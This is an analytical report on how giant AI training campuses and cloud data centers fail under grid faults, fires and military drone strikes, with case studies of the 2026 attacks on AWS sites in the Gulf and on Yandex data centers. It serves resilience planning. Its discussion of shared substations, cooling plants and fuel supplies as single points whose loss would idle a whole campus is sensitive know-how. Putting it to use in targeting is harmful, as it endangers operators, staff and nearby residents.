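# Physical exposure of giant AI training campuses to attack, sabotage and natural hazards

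## What a training campus depends on and how it fails

A training campus is a site of one or more data-center buildings whose chips can work together to train one AI model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, over weeks or months while the chips process a very large body of text and other data. The chips have to exchange results at every step, and distance slows the exchange, so AI companies have concentrated training at a few very large sites. A storm, grid failure, broken pump or attack at one of them can therefore stop a large part of a company's computing. In 2026 drones struck commercial data centers. Most were cloud facilities, which rent computing to many customers and differ from training campuses in ways that affect the damage a strike causes.

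Stargate Abilene, in Texas, illustrates the scale of a training campus. Crusoe built it, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an entry in a directory that the research organization compiles from satellite images, permits and company statements, puts the full campus at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, 824 megawatts (MW) of IT power and $31.2 billion of capital cost as of November 1, 2026. IT power is the power that the computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other overhead. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the previous generation. Abilene has fewer physical chips than H100-equivalents because its chips are newer and faster. Crusoe designed each of the eight buildings for up to 50,000 chips (Crusoe, 2025). Epoch AI's total includes two buildings on the assumption that they take about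 as long to finish as earlier ones did. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had delivered six buildings, with 618 MW.

### From fuel to chip

A campus gets its power from the public grid, from on-site generation (power plants on or next to the campus, usually burning natural gas) or from both. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), at least three of the seven US Stargate sites will use on-site gas plants. These plants spare the developer a long wait for a grid connection, but they make the campus depend on a fuel supply, normally a pipeline. The Abilene site was using both gas and grid power in April 2026.

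Grid power travels over a high-voltage transmission line to a substation, which switches the power and lowers its voltage for a campus or district. The substation lowers the voltage with a large power transformer, which is custom-built and can take years to replace. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for a nonprofit of power engineers, describes the usual path from there. Power runs through the building at roughly 11,000 to 15,000 volts, another transformer lowers it to about 400, and power supplies in the racks (the cabinets that hold the servers) convert it to 54-volt direct current.

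Components further upstream tend to serve more equipment. A failed power supply shuts down part of a rack, while a substation may feed several buildings or the whole campus, and a transmission line or gas pipeline may feed the campus and its neighbors. A component whose loss stops everything that depends on it is a single point of failure. The standard remedy is to install a duplicate, which works well when faults occur one at a time. Duplicates help much less against a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components or sites that were meant to back each other up, such as a flood that reaches both a transformer and its backup.

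Hardening a site means changing it so that damage is less likely, smaller or quicker to repair. Mortenson, the contractor at the Abilene campus, reports in *Abilene Data Center Development* that it built the larger substation with, for example, a spare transformer already in service and a transfer bus, a set of conductors that lets operators shift load from one transformer to another. Such equipment is scarce. Mortenson says the permanent transformers would not all have arrived on schedule, so it installed temporary ones and expected to finish replacing them in October 2026.

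A campus can also lose grid power when nothing on it is broken. It may be cut off by load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers to keep a power grid from collapsing. It may also disconnect during a brief disturbance, when a fault on a distant line makes the voltage sag for a fraction of a second. Data centers are less able to stay connected through such disturbances, an ability called ride-through, than grid operators would like, because their designers chose settings that protect the computers. *Large Load Risk*, from Texas RE, the body that oversees grid reliability in most of Texas, reports that on July 22, 2026, numerous data centers in Northern Virginia switched to backup power after a fault on one transmission line, and roughly 3,000 MW of demand left the grid at once.

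Cooling also needs electricity. Nearly all the power that enters a chip leaves it as heat, and training racks are very dense. In *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments*, a roundtable summary for the data-center advisory firm Uptime Institute, O'Neil (2025) reports that operators put the design limit of most existing facilities at about 15 kilowatts per rack. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives about 140 kilowatts per rack for the company's Fairwater campus near Atlanta. At that density, liquid has to carry the heat from metal plates on the chips to chillers that release it outdoors. Fairwater's AI servers connect to a facility-wide cooling system, so, as with power, many chips share one supply. Cooling failed at Abilene in January 2026. Heat can affect training speed even when the cooling works. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes a daily 1 to 2 percent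 swing in speed to higher midday temperatures.

Finally, a campus depends on fiber-optic links, which connect chips within a building, buildings within the campus, and the campus to the outside world. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains on about 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training). A cluster of that size has to span several buildings. Signals between chips in different buildings take 30 times as long as signals within one rack, and the links between buildings carry less traffic than the chips could send. Meta therefore arranges the calculation so that the most frequent exchanges stay inside one building.

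Those delays limit dispersal, the spreading of computing capacity over several sites, but do not rule it out. Microsoft has connected its Atlanta campus to a sister campus in Wisconsin over a dedicated fiber network because, it says, large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. Cloud companies went much further long ago. They group their data centers into availability zones, which are kept separate from one another so that one failure does not disable two nearby zones. A customer can run the same service in two zones and switch if one fails. A training job that needs most of a campus has no such backup unless its owner keeps a second campus free, which would cost tens of billions of dollars.

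### Interruption, equipment damage and loss of chips

How much a failure matters depends mostly on what is still intact when it ends.

An interruption of minutes to days destroys no equipment. Power or cooling stops, the chips shut down, and work resumes when supply returns. As the Uptime Institute noted at the roundtable O'Neil summarized, training is a batch process carried out before the model has any users, so a ten-minute stop delays the run by ten minutes plus the time needed to repeat any lost work. The same stop is much worse for an online service such as a payment system, which fails every customer who needs it during those ten minutes.

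Damage to power or cooling equipment takes longer to fix. The chips are unharmed but useless until someone repairs or replaces a transformer, a switchboard or a chiller plant, which can take months. An outage that long is at least as disruptive to training as to a cloud service, since the cloud service can move to another zone.

Ordinary operation causes some of this damage. Tens of thousands of chips may raise or cut their power use at the same moment, for instance when they all pause to save their work. Malik (2026), reporting for Bloomberg, found that such swings make batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out far sooner than their owners expected. Microsoft says it counters the swings at Atlanta with software that adds filler work in quiet moments, power limits that the GPUs enforce themselves, and on-site energy storage.

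Destruction of the chips is the most expensive case. One Abilene building represents about $3.9 billion in Epoch AI's figures. The first building took about 16 months from land clearing to operation. About three months passed between the first chip deliveries and full operation, and Oracle already had chips on order. An owner who lost a building without warning would have to compete for replacements with buyers who had already placed orders, so recovery would probably take at least three months even if the shell, power and cooling survived.

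A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training, from which work can resume after a stop. O'Neil's roundtable warned that when an entire site goes down "the model can be lost" and the owner has to start over. This is true if every checkpoint is stored on the site and that storage is lost too. Keeping a copy elsewhere removes the danger and costs little compared with anything else on a campus. If the campus is destroyed, an owner with an off-site copy still loses the chips and time, but keeps what may be months of finished work.

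### Checkpoint arithmetic

Training needs checkpoints even without attacks or grid failures. In the usual synchronous method, all chips advance together, so one failed GPU can force the whole job to restart. Meta's Llama 3 run, on about 16,000 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Problems with the building cause very few such interruptions. When Salpekar and colleagues classified roughly 680 interruptions of a later job on 32,000 GPUs, memory faults were the most common cause, and system cooling accounted for two. Developers built fast recovery to deal with broken chips, and it also works for short power cuts.

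A stop costs, on average, half the checkpoint interval plus the restart time. The half comes from assuming that a failure is equally likely at any moment between two saves. Saving more often reduces the loss, but each save takes time too. Call the time to save *S*, the interval *T* and the mean time between failures *M*. Saving then takes up a fraction *S*/*T* of the running time, and repeated work takes up *T*/(2*M*). Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the formula that the computer scientist John Young published in 1974:

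*T* = √(2 × *S* × *M*)

If a save takes 1 minute and failures come 3 hours apart on average, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes. The average failure then destroys nine and a half minutes of work. Saving and repeating lost work together take about 10.5 percent of the time, which is why engineers work to make saves faster. At 5 seconds per save, the best interval falls to about five and a half minutes and the overhead to 3 percent.

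Real runs follow the rule loosely. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a training job on 504 GPUs, examined 23 runs that ended abnormally. They lost 0.98 hours of work on average, close to the predicted half of the 2.2-hour checkpoint interval. The losses varied widely. Operators timed some stops to come just after a save, while unexpected failures lost two to three hours. The job also saved about a third as often as the formula recommends. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), which describes the trillion-parameter model Ling-1T, derives the same formula and reports saving every 48 minutes.

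The formula is a weaker guide at the largest scale, because more chips mean more failures and slower restarts. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) projects a failure every 30 minutes at 96,000 GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues estimate one every 18 minutes at 100,000, with up to 10 minutes to restart. A 10-minute restart would leave 8 productive minutes out of 18, or 44 percent, before counting repeated work. *SPARe* uses a version of the formula that includes restart time. With Meta's figures of 18 and 10 minutes and a one-minute save, it gives an interval of about eight and a half minutes between saves, compared with six from Young's formula. Neither interval shortens the restart itself.

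Meta's new method avoids restarting the whole cluster when a chip fails. It divides the cluster into replicas, groups of thousands of GPUs that each hold a full copy of the model and work on different data. Only the replica with the failed chip restarts, and the others carry on. In Meta's measurements on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised productive time to 80 percent. Each replica stays inside one building and different replicas occupy different buildings, so a run could in principle survive the loss of a building at reduced speed. However, Meta designed the method for failed chips and servers, and its published measurements do not cover the loss of a building.

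### The cost of an idle day

Abilene's $31.2 billion, spread evenly over five years, comes to about $17 million a day, or $12,000 a minute. This assumes that the whole campus is worthless after five years and that an outage idles all of it.

On this basis, a 20-minute stop, split evenly between repeating lost work and restarting, costs about $240,000. A three-day outage costs about $51 million. A three-month wait for a transformer costs about $1.5 billion, roughly 5 percent of what the campus cost to build, even if no chips are damaged.

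This calculation omits electricity, staff and the return on capital, and it writes off buildings as fast as chips although buildings last much longer. In Epoch AI's fuller model of a typical US data center with 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW) of IT power, owning and running the center costs $8.5 million per MW a year. For Abilene's 824 MW, that is about $19 million a day, though an idle campus would save some of this on electricity. The lifespan of the chips matters more than any of these corrections. The daily cost would be about $29 million if they last three years and about $16 million if they last seven.

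Neither calculation includes the loss from finishing a model late. For a company in a close race, that may be the largest loss, and nobody outside the company can quantify it.

### Why some developers buy less backup

A conventional data center has two stages of backup power. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with electronics, takes over the moment grid power falters and lasts long enough for generators to start. According to Meier and colleagues, that is one to two minutes at the largest cloud sites and 10 to 15 minutes at sites that serve financial customers. Training centers typically have no UPS for their computing equipment, because the batteries cost more than they save when a checkpoint limits the loss to minutes of work.

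Microsoft chose its Atlanta site for the reliable grid supply and says it could therefore do without the usual backup for the GPUs there, including UPS batteries, generators and dual-corded distribution, in which two separate feeds reach the same equipment. It says this lowers costs for customers and allows a faster launch. The statement covers only the GPUs, and Microsoft does not say what protects the data storage, network or cooling. The site does have energy storage, but its purpose is to smooth power swings.

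Microsoft also says that the site can achieve "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost", meaning power 99.99 percent of the time at the price of 99.9 percent. The higher standard allows 53 minutes without power a year, and the lower one nearly nine hours. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts the campus at 636 MW of IT power and $24.1 billion, so an idle day there costs about $13 million by the same five-year method. The roughly eight extra hours without power would therefore cost a little over $4 million a year. Batteries and generators for 636 MW seem unlikely to pay for themselves by saving that amount.

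Backup equipment also causes failures. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) found that faults in UPS systems, transfer switches and generators dominate. It also found that lithium-ion batteries in UPS systems have clearly contributed to a gradual rise in major fires, though rapid growth in the number of sites may explain part of the rise.

The calculation is sound for short, frequent outages but is a poor guide to a rare long one. An average of 53 minutes a year could mean decades of perfect supply followed by a blackout of several days. Microsoft's figure also describes what the site is capable of rather than its record, as Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* dates the start of operation to October 2025. Leaving out the UPS barely changes the exposure to a long blackout, because the batteries would run out within minutes. Leaving out generators increases that exposure,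 because only generators with fuel could keep the chips running throughout the blackout.

Other developers have chosen differently. Crusoe planned gas turbines as backup for Abilene. Meier and colleagues list backup power as a normal feature of AI data centers, even those without a UPS.

The argument for less backup also assumes that the chips are used only for training. Crusoe built Abilene for both training and inference, the running of finished models for users. Microsoft says Fairwater's work includes reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and producing synthetic data. Participants in O'Neil's roundtable agreed that resilience becomes more critical once a model serves customers. A campus that moves from training to inference will still have the backup its builders chose for training, unless someone pays to add more.

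## Drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in 2026

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three cloud data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain. Backup power, which protects a data center against a grid failure or a broken part, was little help. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes the attack as apparently the first deliberate use of air strikes against data centers in a war. Six months after the attack, AWS told customers that it could not recover some of their data.

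### The strikes and AWS's account of them

The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, and Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and Gulf states that host US bases. At about 4:30 p.m. UAE time on March 1, "objects" struck an AWS data center and caused "sparks and fire", according to the company's first notice, quoted in CRN's *‘Objects’ Strike, Spark Fire At AWS Data Center In The Middle East*. The building was in mec1-az2, one of three availability zones in AWS's UAE region. 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai* noted that customers also reported outages in a second zone, mec1-az3.

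AWS first mentioned drones on the afternoon of March 2, Pacific time, when it said that they had hit two of its UAE facilities directly and that another had come down near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Bloomberg Law's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that the company expected recovery "to be prolonged given the nature of the physical damage involved". A day later, AWS said that repairs in the UAE were progressing.

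On April 1, *Iran Hits Bahrain Site Hosting Amazon Web Services* (Kanchwala, 2026) cited local reports that Iranian missiles had hit the headquarters in Bahrain of the telecommunications company Batelco, which housed AWS equipment. Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. AWS later confirmed that it lost a second Bahrain availability zone in April and that the whole region then went offline. The dates fit, but Amazon has not confirmed that the reported strike caused the loss of the zone.

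AWS said in the spring that its UAE region could not "reliably support customer applications", although some workloads still ran normally. Tom's Hardware reported in *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* that AWS expected repairs to take months.

On July 21, after fighting between the United States and Iran had resumed, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed that several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, noted that nobody had independently verified the claim. BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* added that the AWS status page showed no new damage and no increase in the expected recovery time. This is weak evidence against a hit, because the region was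 already offline and a strike would not have interrupted any service. Some later coverage treats the missile strike as fact.

In two notices posted on September 15, AWS said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in the UAE zone mec1-az2. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* quotes both. AWS was still working on mec1-az1 and mec1-az3, so by then it counted all three UAE zones as affected. It promised further news on the UAE "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure*, published on October 26, 2026, still relied on the September update.

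### How a small strike disables a whole building

AWS said the strikes damaged the buildings' structure and disrupted their power supply, and that fighting the fires caused water damage. A drone can hit only a small part of a large data center, but the response to the fires spread the loss much further.

In mec1-az2, firefighters shut off both the grid supply and the generators while they worked, so a second grid feed or a larger set of generators would not have helped. Every server in the building lost power once any batteries ran down, including servers far from the fire. AWS needed the fire department's permission to restore power, and TechRadar's *AWS UAE data center hit by outage following military strikes* reported that recovery could take several hours after that.

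Water then reached equipment that the drones had missed. AWS mentioned "fire suppression activities", which could mean hoses or sprinklers. Tom's Hardware reported that the water came from emergency workers, while an early EnterpriseAM article attributed it to the buildings' own suppression systems. Either way, technicians would have had to dry, inspect and test the wet electronics before switching them on again, and some may have been beyond repair.

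In Bahrain, a drone exploded near the AWS facility without hitting it and still caused enough damage to put an availability zone out of action. AWS has not disclosed how many servers it lost at any of the sites, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the permanent data loss came from the explosions, the fires or the water.

The sites had ordinary commercial security. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) describes guards, fences, video surveillance and alarms, all of which AWS intended to stop intruders on the ground. AWS also advertises redundant power, water and telecommunications connections. These protect against the loss of one supply, but a fire inside the building can make them all useless at once.

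### Why the availability zones failed

AWS divides its cloud into 39 geographic regions. Each has at least three availability zones, all within 100 kilometers of one another so that data can travel between them with little delay. Moving customers to another zone after a failure takes spare capacity. To keep all its customers running, a region with three equal zones needs 1.5 times the capacity they are using if one zone fails, and three times if two fail. Mike Chapple, an information technology professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that Amazon can lose a single data center with little effect, but that after several losses "there simply isn't enough remaining capacity to handle all the work".

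On March 1, AWS said that its other UAE zones were "functioning normally", but on the same status page it reported significant error rates in S3, its main storage service, and DynamoDB, a database service. AWS runs both services across a region's zones, so a customer whose own servers were in an undamaged zone could still have problems if its software depended on either service.

In September, AWS said that the damage in Bahrain had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. This was a common-cause failure, because although the zones were in separate buildings and, by AWS's description, had separate power supplies, they were all in a country that Iran was attacking, and 100 kilometers is a short distance for a military drone or missile.

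A shared cause can make losing several zones in the same year much more likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 in 400 chance of a long outage in any given year. If the outages are independent, the chance of losing at least two zones in the same year is about 3 × (1/400)², or 1 in 53,000. Now suppose instead that the only risk is a wartime attack on the country, which has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and disables each zone with a probability of one half, independently of the others. The risk to each zone is still 1 in 400. However, an attack has an even chance of disabling at least two of the three, so the chance of losing two or more in a year is also 1 in 400, more than 130 times as high as before.

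The Bahrain strikes had this effect even though they were not simultaneous. AWS lost the first zone in March and had not restored it when it lost the second in April. If it had repaired the first zone within a week or two, the April loss would probably have been an ordinary single-zone failure. The long repairs gave Iran weeks in which one more hit could take the whole region offline.

The gap also gave customers time to move their work out of Bahrain, which AWS began recommending after the first zone failed. Most did so before April. Customers with recent copies in distant regions generally recovered.

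AWS has three regions in the Middle East, in the UAE, Bahrain and Israel, and Iran attacked all three countries. A UAE company that followed the usual advice to use a second region, but kept its only backup in Bahrain, could still have lost both copies. AWS advised customers to move to the United States, Europe or the Asia-Pacific.

### Effects on customers and costs to Amazon

The March outages disrupted banking, payments, delivery apps and business software across the Gulf. EnterpriseAM reported outages or slow service at companies including the ride-hailing company Careem, the food-delivery service Talabat, the trading app Sarwa and the financial companies Alaan and Hubpay. All five were working again within days. EnterpriseAM's own website also went down. Its staff moved the site to another AWS region and restored the missing data by hand from their local systems.

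The disruption stayed in the region, unlike earlier AWS software faults that caused outages worldwide. Most customers temporarily lost service and then had the inconvenience of moving elsewhere. Customers who had kept the only copy of their data in Bahrain or mec1-az2 lost it permanently, and AWS has not said how many were affected in this way.

Amazon has disclosed little about its own losses. It confirmed that it was waiving all March charges for customers in the two regions, according to Network World's *Amazon waives entire month’s AWS charges after Iranian drone attack* (2026). Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* puts the waiver at about $150 million, a press estimate that Yahoo Finance's *Amazon loses $150M after drones hit its data centers* attributes to Forbes. Yahoo Finance also says that insurance did not cover the damage.

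The waiver was small for Amazon, at about 0.4 percent of the $37.6 billion in AWS sales it reported for the first quarter (Amazon, 2026). The company did not mention the strikes in its list of highlights for the quarter. If the two regions normally earn $150 million a month, seven months without charges would cost Amazon about $1 billion in revenue. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because customers who moved to other AWS regions pay for the service there. Amazon has not published the cost of repairs and replacement servers, which would be additional.

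### Iran's stated reasons

After the March strikes, the Iranian news agency Fars wrote on Telegram that Iran had hit the Bahrain facility on purpose, to find out how such data centers were helping its enemy's armed forces and intelligence services. The US military uses AWS, including, according to Kahn, to run Anthropic's language model Claude for some intelligence functions. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim, and it is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any military computing.

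Iran probably targeted the data centers in the UAE deliberately, but it is unclear whether it did so in Bahrain. Direct hits on two buildings of the same company are unlikely to be a coincidence, although Iran was also firing at many places in and around Dubai on March 1. Fars made its claim about Bahrain, but the drone there came down near the data center, so it may have missed its target or been aimed at something else.

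In late March, Iran's IRGC published a list of 18 companies it might attack, including large US technology companies and G42, the Emirati company that leads the UAE's AI campus project. The reported strike on Batelco came a day after the IRGC threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple. In April the IRGC also claimed to have hit a data center in Dubai with links to Oracle, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

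In July the IRGC gave a different reason. AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* reported that the IRGC said it had attacked Amazon's infrastructure in retaliation for US air strikes on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. An AI company choosing where to build could answer the March accusation by keeping military work off a site, but the site could still be attacked in retaliation because it is valuable and American.

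By October the threats extended to business partners. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, warned governments, funds and firms in the region not to provide finance, land or energy to AI and data companies that he accused of "aiding invasions". A local power supplier or landowner could therefore become a target for doing business with one of these companies.

### What carries over to a training campus

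For a training campus, the most important finding is how slow the repairs were. AWS had not restored full service in either region by September 15, 198 days after the first strike. At the $17 million a day estimated earlier for an idle Abilene campus, 198 days would cost about $3.4 billion, or 11 percent of what the campus cost to build. If only one of the eight buildings were idle, the cost would be about $420 million, plus any replacement chips.

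A campus in a country at peace would probably recover faster from a single attack than AWS did. AWS had to plan repairs while strikes continued, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz delayed deliveries to construction projects in the Gulf. The company also had less reason to hurry once most of its customers had moved. Still, the estimate of at least three months to replace the chips in a lost building looks optimistic for a site that remains under threat, since an owner may not want to install billions of dollars of chips until the fighting stops.

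Firefighting would cause the same problems at a training campus, possibly at greater cost. An Abilene building represents about $3.9 billion, much of it in densely packed racks, so water in one hall could ruin very expensive equipment. Emergency crews would also cut power to a burning building whether or not it had generators, so Microsoft's decision not to back up the GPUs at its Atlanta site with generators would make little difference in such a fire.

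Data loss is a smaller problem for training than it was for AWS's customers. A bank's records change with every transaction and may exist nowhere else, whereas an off-site checkpoint protects a training run. With common training methods, a checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs about 14 terabytes. A link of 100 gigabits per second could send that in about 19 minutes. The Gulf strikes show that distance matters, because a copy across the campus, or in a neighboring country that the same enemy can reach, may be lost along with the original.

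Computing capacity lost at a giant AI training campus would be harder to replace than the capacity AWS lost. AWS could move its customers to other regions because each used a small part of its worldwide network, and it could keep charging them there. The operator of a training run that fills most of a campus can rarely find comparable capacity elsewhere.

The buildings on an AI training campus are much closer together than availability zones are, and they often share a substation, a gas supply or a cooling plant. If a strike damaged one building but left the shared systems working, the others could keep running, much as part of the UAE region did in the spring. A hit on a shared system could stop every building on the campus, including undamaged ones.

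## Drone strikes on Yandex's data centers in October 2026

Between October 8 and 11, 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. Two housed supercomputers that Yandex used to train its AI models, so this case is closer to an attack on a training campus than the Amazon strikes were. Early reports suggested that the drones had destroyed the supercomputers, but Yandex later said they were undamaged. Its cloud platform took six weeks to return to normal.

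### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers

The Yandex strikes followed about a month of Russian attacks on data centers in Kyiv. A Russian missile had destroyed a Ukrainian government backup data center in February 2022, but *«Скорбная Data»* (2026), a chronology by the Russian-language broadcaster RTVI, dates the systematic campaign to September 2026. The first strikes did little harm because cloud providers moved most services to backup sites. On September 23, a larger attack disrupted internet access for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Over the next three days, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russian strikes on Kyiv data centers disrupt operations*, Russia destroyed a data center hosting the provider MiroHost, damaged one belonging to Datagroup and twice hit one belonging to Cosmonova, which interrupted several television channels.

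The effect on customers depended on whether their provider had another site. Datagroup said all its services kept running from backup sites, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026), while Cosmonova had to shut down. The Parkovyi data center in central Kyiv closed permanently, but its operator had placed clients' data at backup sites in the European Union, according to UNN's *The "Parkovyi" data center in Kyiv has completely ceased operations* (2026).

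Russia's Defense Ministry claimed that its targets provided communications and computing to Ukraine's armed forces. Ukraine had made a similar argument in February, when its drone forces struck a data center in Prymorsk, in the occupied part of the Zaporizhzhia region. The unit responsible said its targets supported Russian energy, aviation or communications there (Oladimeji, 2026).

### Three sites in four days

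On the morning of October 8, Yandex acknowledged an "incident" at its data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and said the site had stopped completely. Later that day, Yandex said it could not yet confirm that the equipment could be restored, according to Interfax's *"Яндекс" пока не может подтвердить возможность восстановления ЦОДа в Сасове*. The regional governor reported a roof fire at an industrial site. On October 9, a second attack disabled several modules of the data center in Kaluga, southwest of Moscow. A third attack then shut down the data center in Vladimir, east of Moscow. Yandex said none of its employees were hurt.

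Yandex says the Vladimir attack happened on the night of October 11, according to Help Net Security's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex data centers*. UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026) gives the night of October 10. Both probably mean the night between Saturday, October 10, and Sunday, October 11, because the governor was already describing repairs by Sunday morning.

The governor said that drones had started a fire in Vladimir and knocked out two substations that supply 5,000 residents. Authorities began evacuating the nearest residents. By Sunday morning, crews had restored heating, water and about 80 percent of the electricity in the affected areas, according to Free Press Journal. It is unclear whether the data center stopped because the damaged substations cut its power or for other reasons. Russia's Defense Ministry claimed to have shot down 479 drones over 16 regions that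 night. If so, enough drones got through to close a major data center even though air defenses stopped hundreds of others.

On October 14, a drone hit a data center belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, in Balakovo, in the Saratov region. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* says the site was still under construction, which would explain why the bank reported no effect on its operations. Four days later, a drone hit a data center near St. Petersburg belonging to VK, a social media company, which said its services kept running.

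### Why Yandex's other sites could not take over

After the Sasovo strike, Yandex told cloud customers to move their work to its other availability zones. After the Vladimir strike, it called the remaining capacity "unstable" and told them to use any other recovery plans they had. Customers who followed the first advice could have moved their work to a data center that drones hit one or three days later.

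More than 80 services failed or ran poorly after the third strike. They included virtual machines, storage, databases and the interface other companies use to access YandexGPT, Yandex's language model. Consumers had trouble with payments, taxis and food delivery. The outages also affected companies that rely on Yandex's cloud, such as Russian Railways, the mobile operator MegaFon and the supermarket chain Magnit.

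Reuters counts five major Yandex data centers, and the Russian outlet RBC six. By the same arithmetic as for AWS's zones, a company with five equal sites needs 1.25 times the capacity it uses to keep running after losing one site, and 2.5 times to keep running after losing three. Yandex's shortfall was somewhat smaller than this implies because part of Kaluga survived, but few companies would pay for that much idle equipment.

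The three damaged sites are more than 200 kilometers from one another, at least twice the maximum distance between AWS zones in the same region. That distance is enough to protect against a flood or a local blackout, but it did not help against an opponent whose drones could reach all three sites.

Russian policy had also left customers with few alternatives. Таралеж's *Центровете за данни* cites Maria Kolomychenko, a journalist at the Russian outlet The Bell, who said that the law requires companies to keep certain data in Russia and that officials had pressed them to use Russian cloud providers. Ukraine, by contrast, moved some of its data abroad after the 2022 invasion. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* reports that much of Ukraine's digital infrastructure runs on AWS, so operators can move services to another country when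 a site in Kyiv fails.

Before the strikes, Yandex had been concentrating its computing. CNews' *«Яндекс» модернизировал дата-центры для быстрого внедрения ИИ* (2026) reported in June that the company was adopting campuses of several data centers with shared external infrastructure and up to 180 MW of power, partly to support AI. In late October, Yandex told investors that it was moving toward a more distributed model, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). Distributing computing is easier for a cloud service than for a large training run.

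Another claimed effect, a drop in Russian bot activity on social media, remains unproven. People shared a chart from the internet company Cloudflare that showed much less automated traffic from Yandex's network, and Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky suggested that the strikes had improved social media. Ilya Lozovsky, an editor at the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, pointed out that the chart measures traffic such as search engine requests, not social media bots.

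### Recovery by December

Yandex restored its key cloud services by October 23 and said the platform was back to normal from November 19, 42 days after the first strike, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026). AWS had not restored full service in either of its damaged Gulf regions after 198 days.

Yandex recovered faster largely because it used other buildings. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports that Yandex said in a December 2 broadcast that it had opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months. ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026) reports that, according to Russia's digital minister, Yandex had prepared reserve sites in advance and his ministry had helped it find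 more. The return to normal service is therefore not evidence that Sasovo and Vladimir had reopened. AWS had less need for new buildings in the Gulf because it could direct customers to data centers in other countries.

The owner of a training campus could not recover this way as easily. Many existing data centers can house ordinary cloud servers, but very few can supply the 140 kilowatts and liquid cooling that each training rack needs.

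Yandex recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data. It said the other 2.84 percent was permanently lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who had used Yandex's backup service lost no data. Prime's *"Яндекс" восстановил доступ более чем к 97% данных в Yandex Cloud* (2026) adds that Yandex now turns backup on by default for new virtual machines.

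Yandex Disk, the company's file-storage service, kept copies of each file at different sites. By November 30, Yandex had restored access to 99.99 percent of the data and had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was lost. The recovery still took several weeks because engineers had to reassemble racks of drives and reconstruct damaged files. An AI developer could face a similar delay if its latest checkpoint survived only on drives inside a damaged building.

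### What happened to the supercomputers

Two of Yandex's three supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were at Sasovo, and the third, Galushkin, was at Vladimir. All three use Nvidia A100 chips, which are a generation older than the H100. Yandex trained YandexGPT on them.

The three machines are tiny by the standards of a US training campus. Volny's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra* gives peak speeds that add up to about 70 petaflops, or 70 million billion calculations a second. Nvidia rates an A100 at 19.5 trillion such calculations a second, so the machines have roughly 3,600 chips. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100 in AI training, so the machines are equivalent to about 1,200 H100s, roughly a thousandth of the full Abilene campus.

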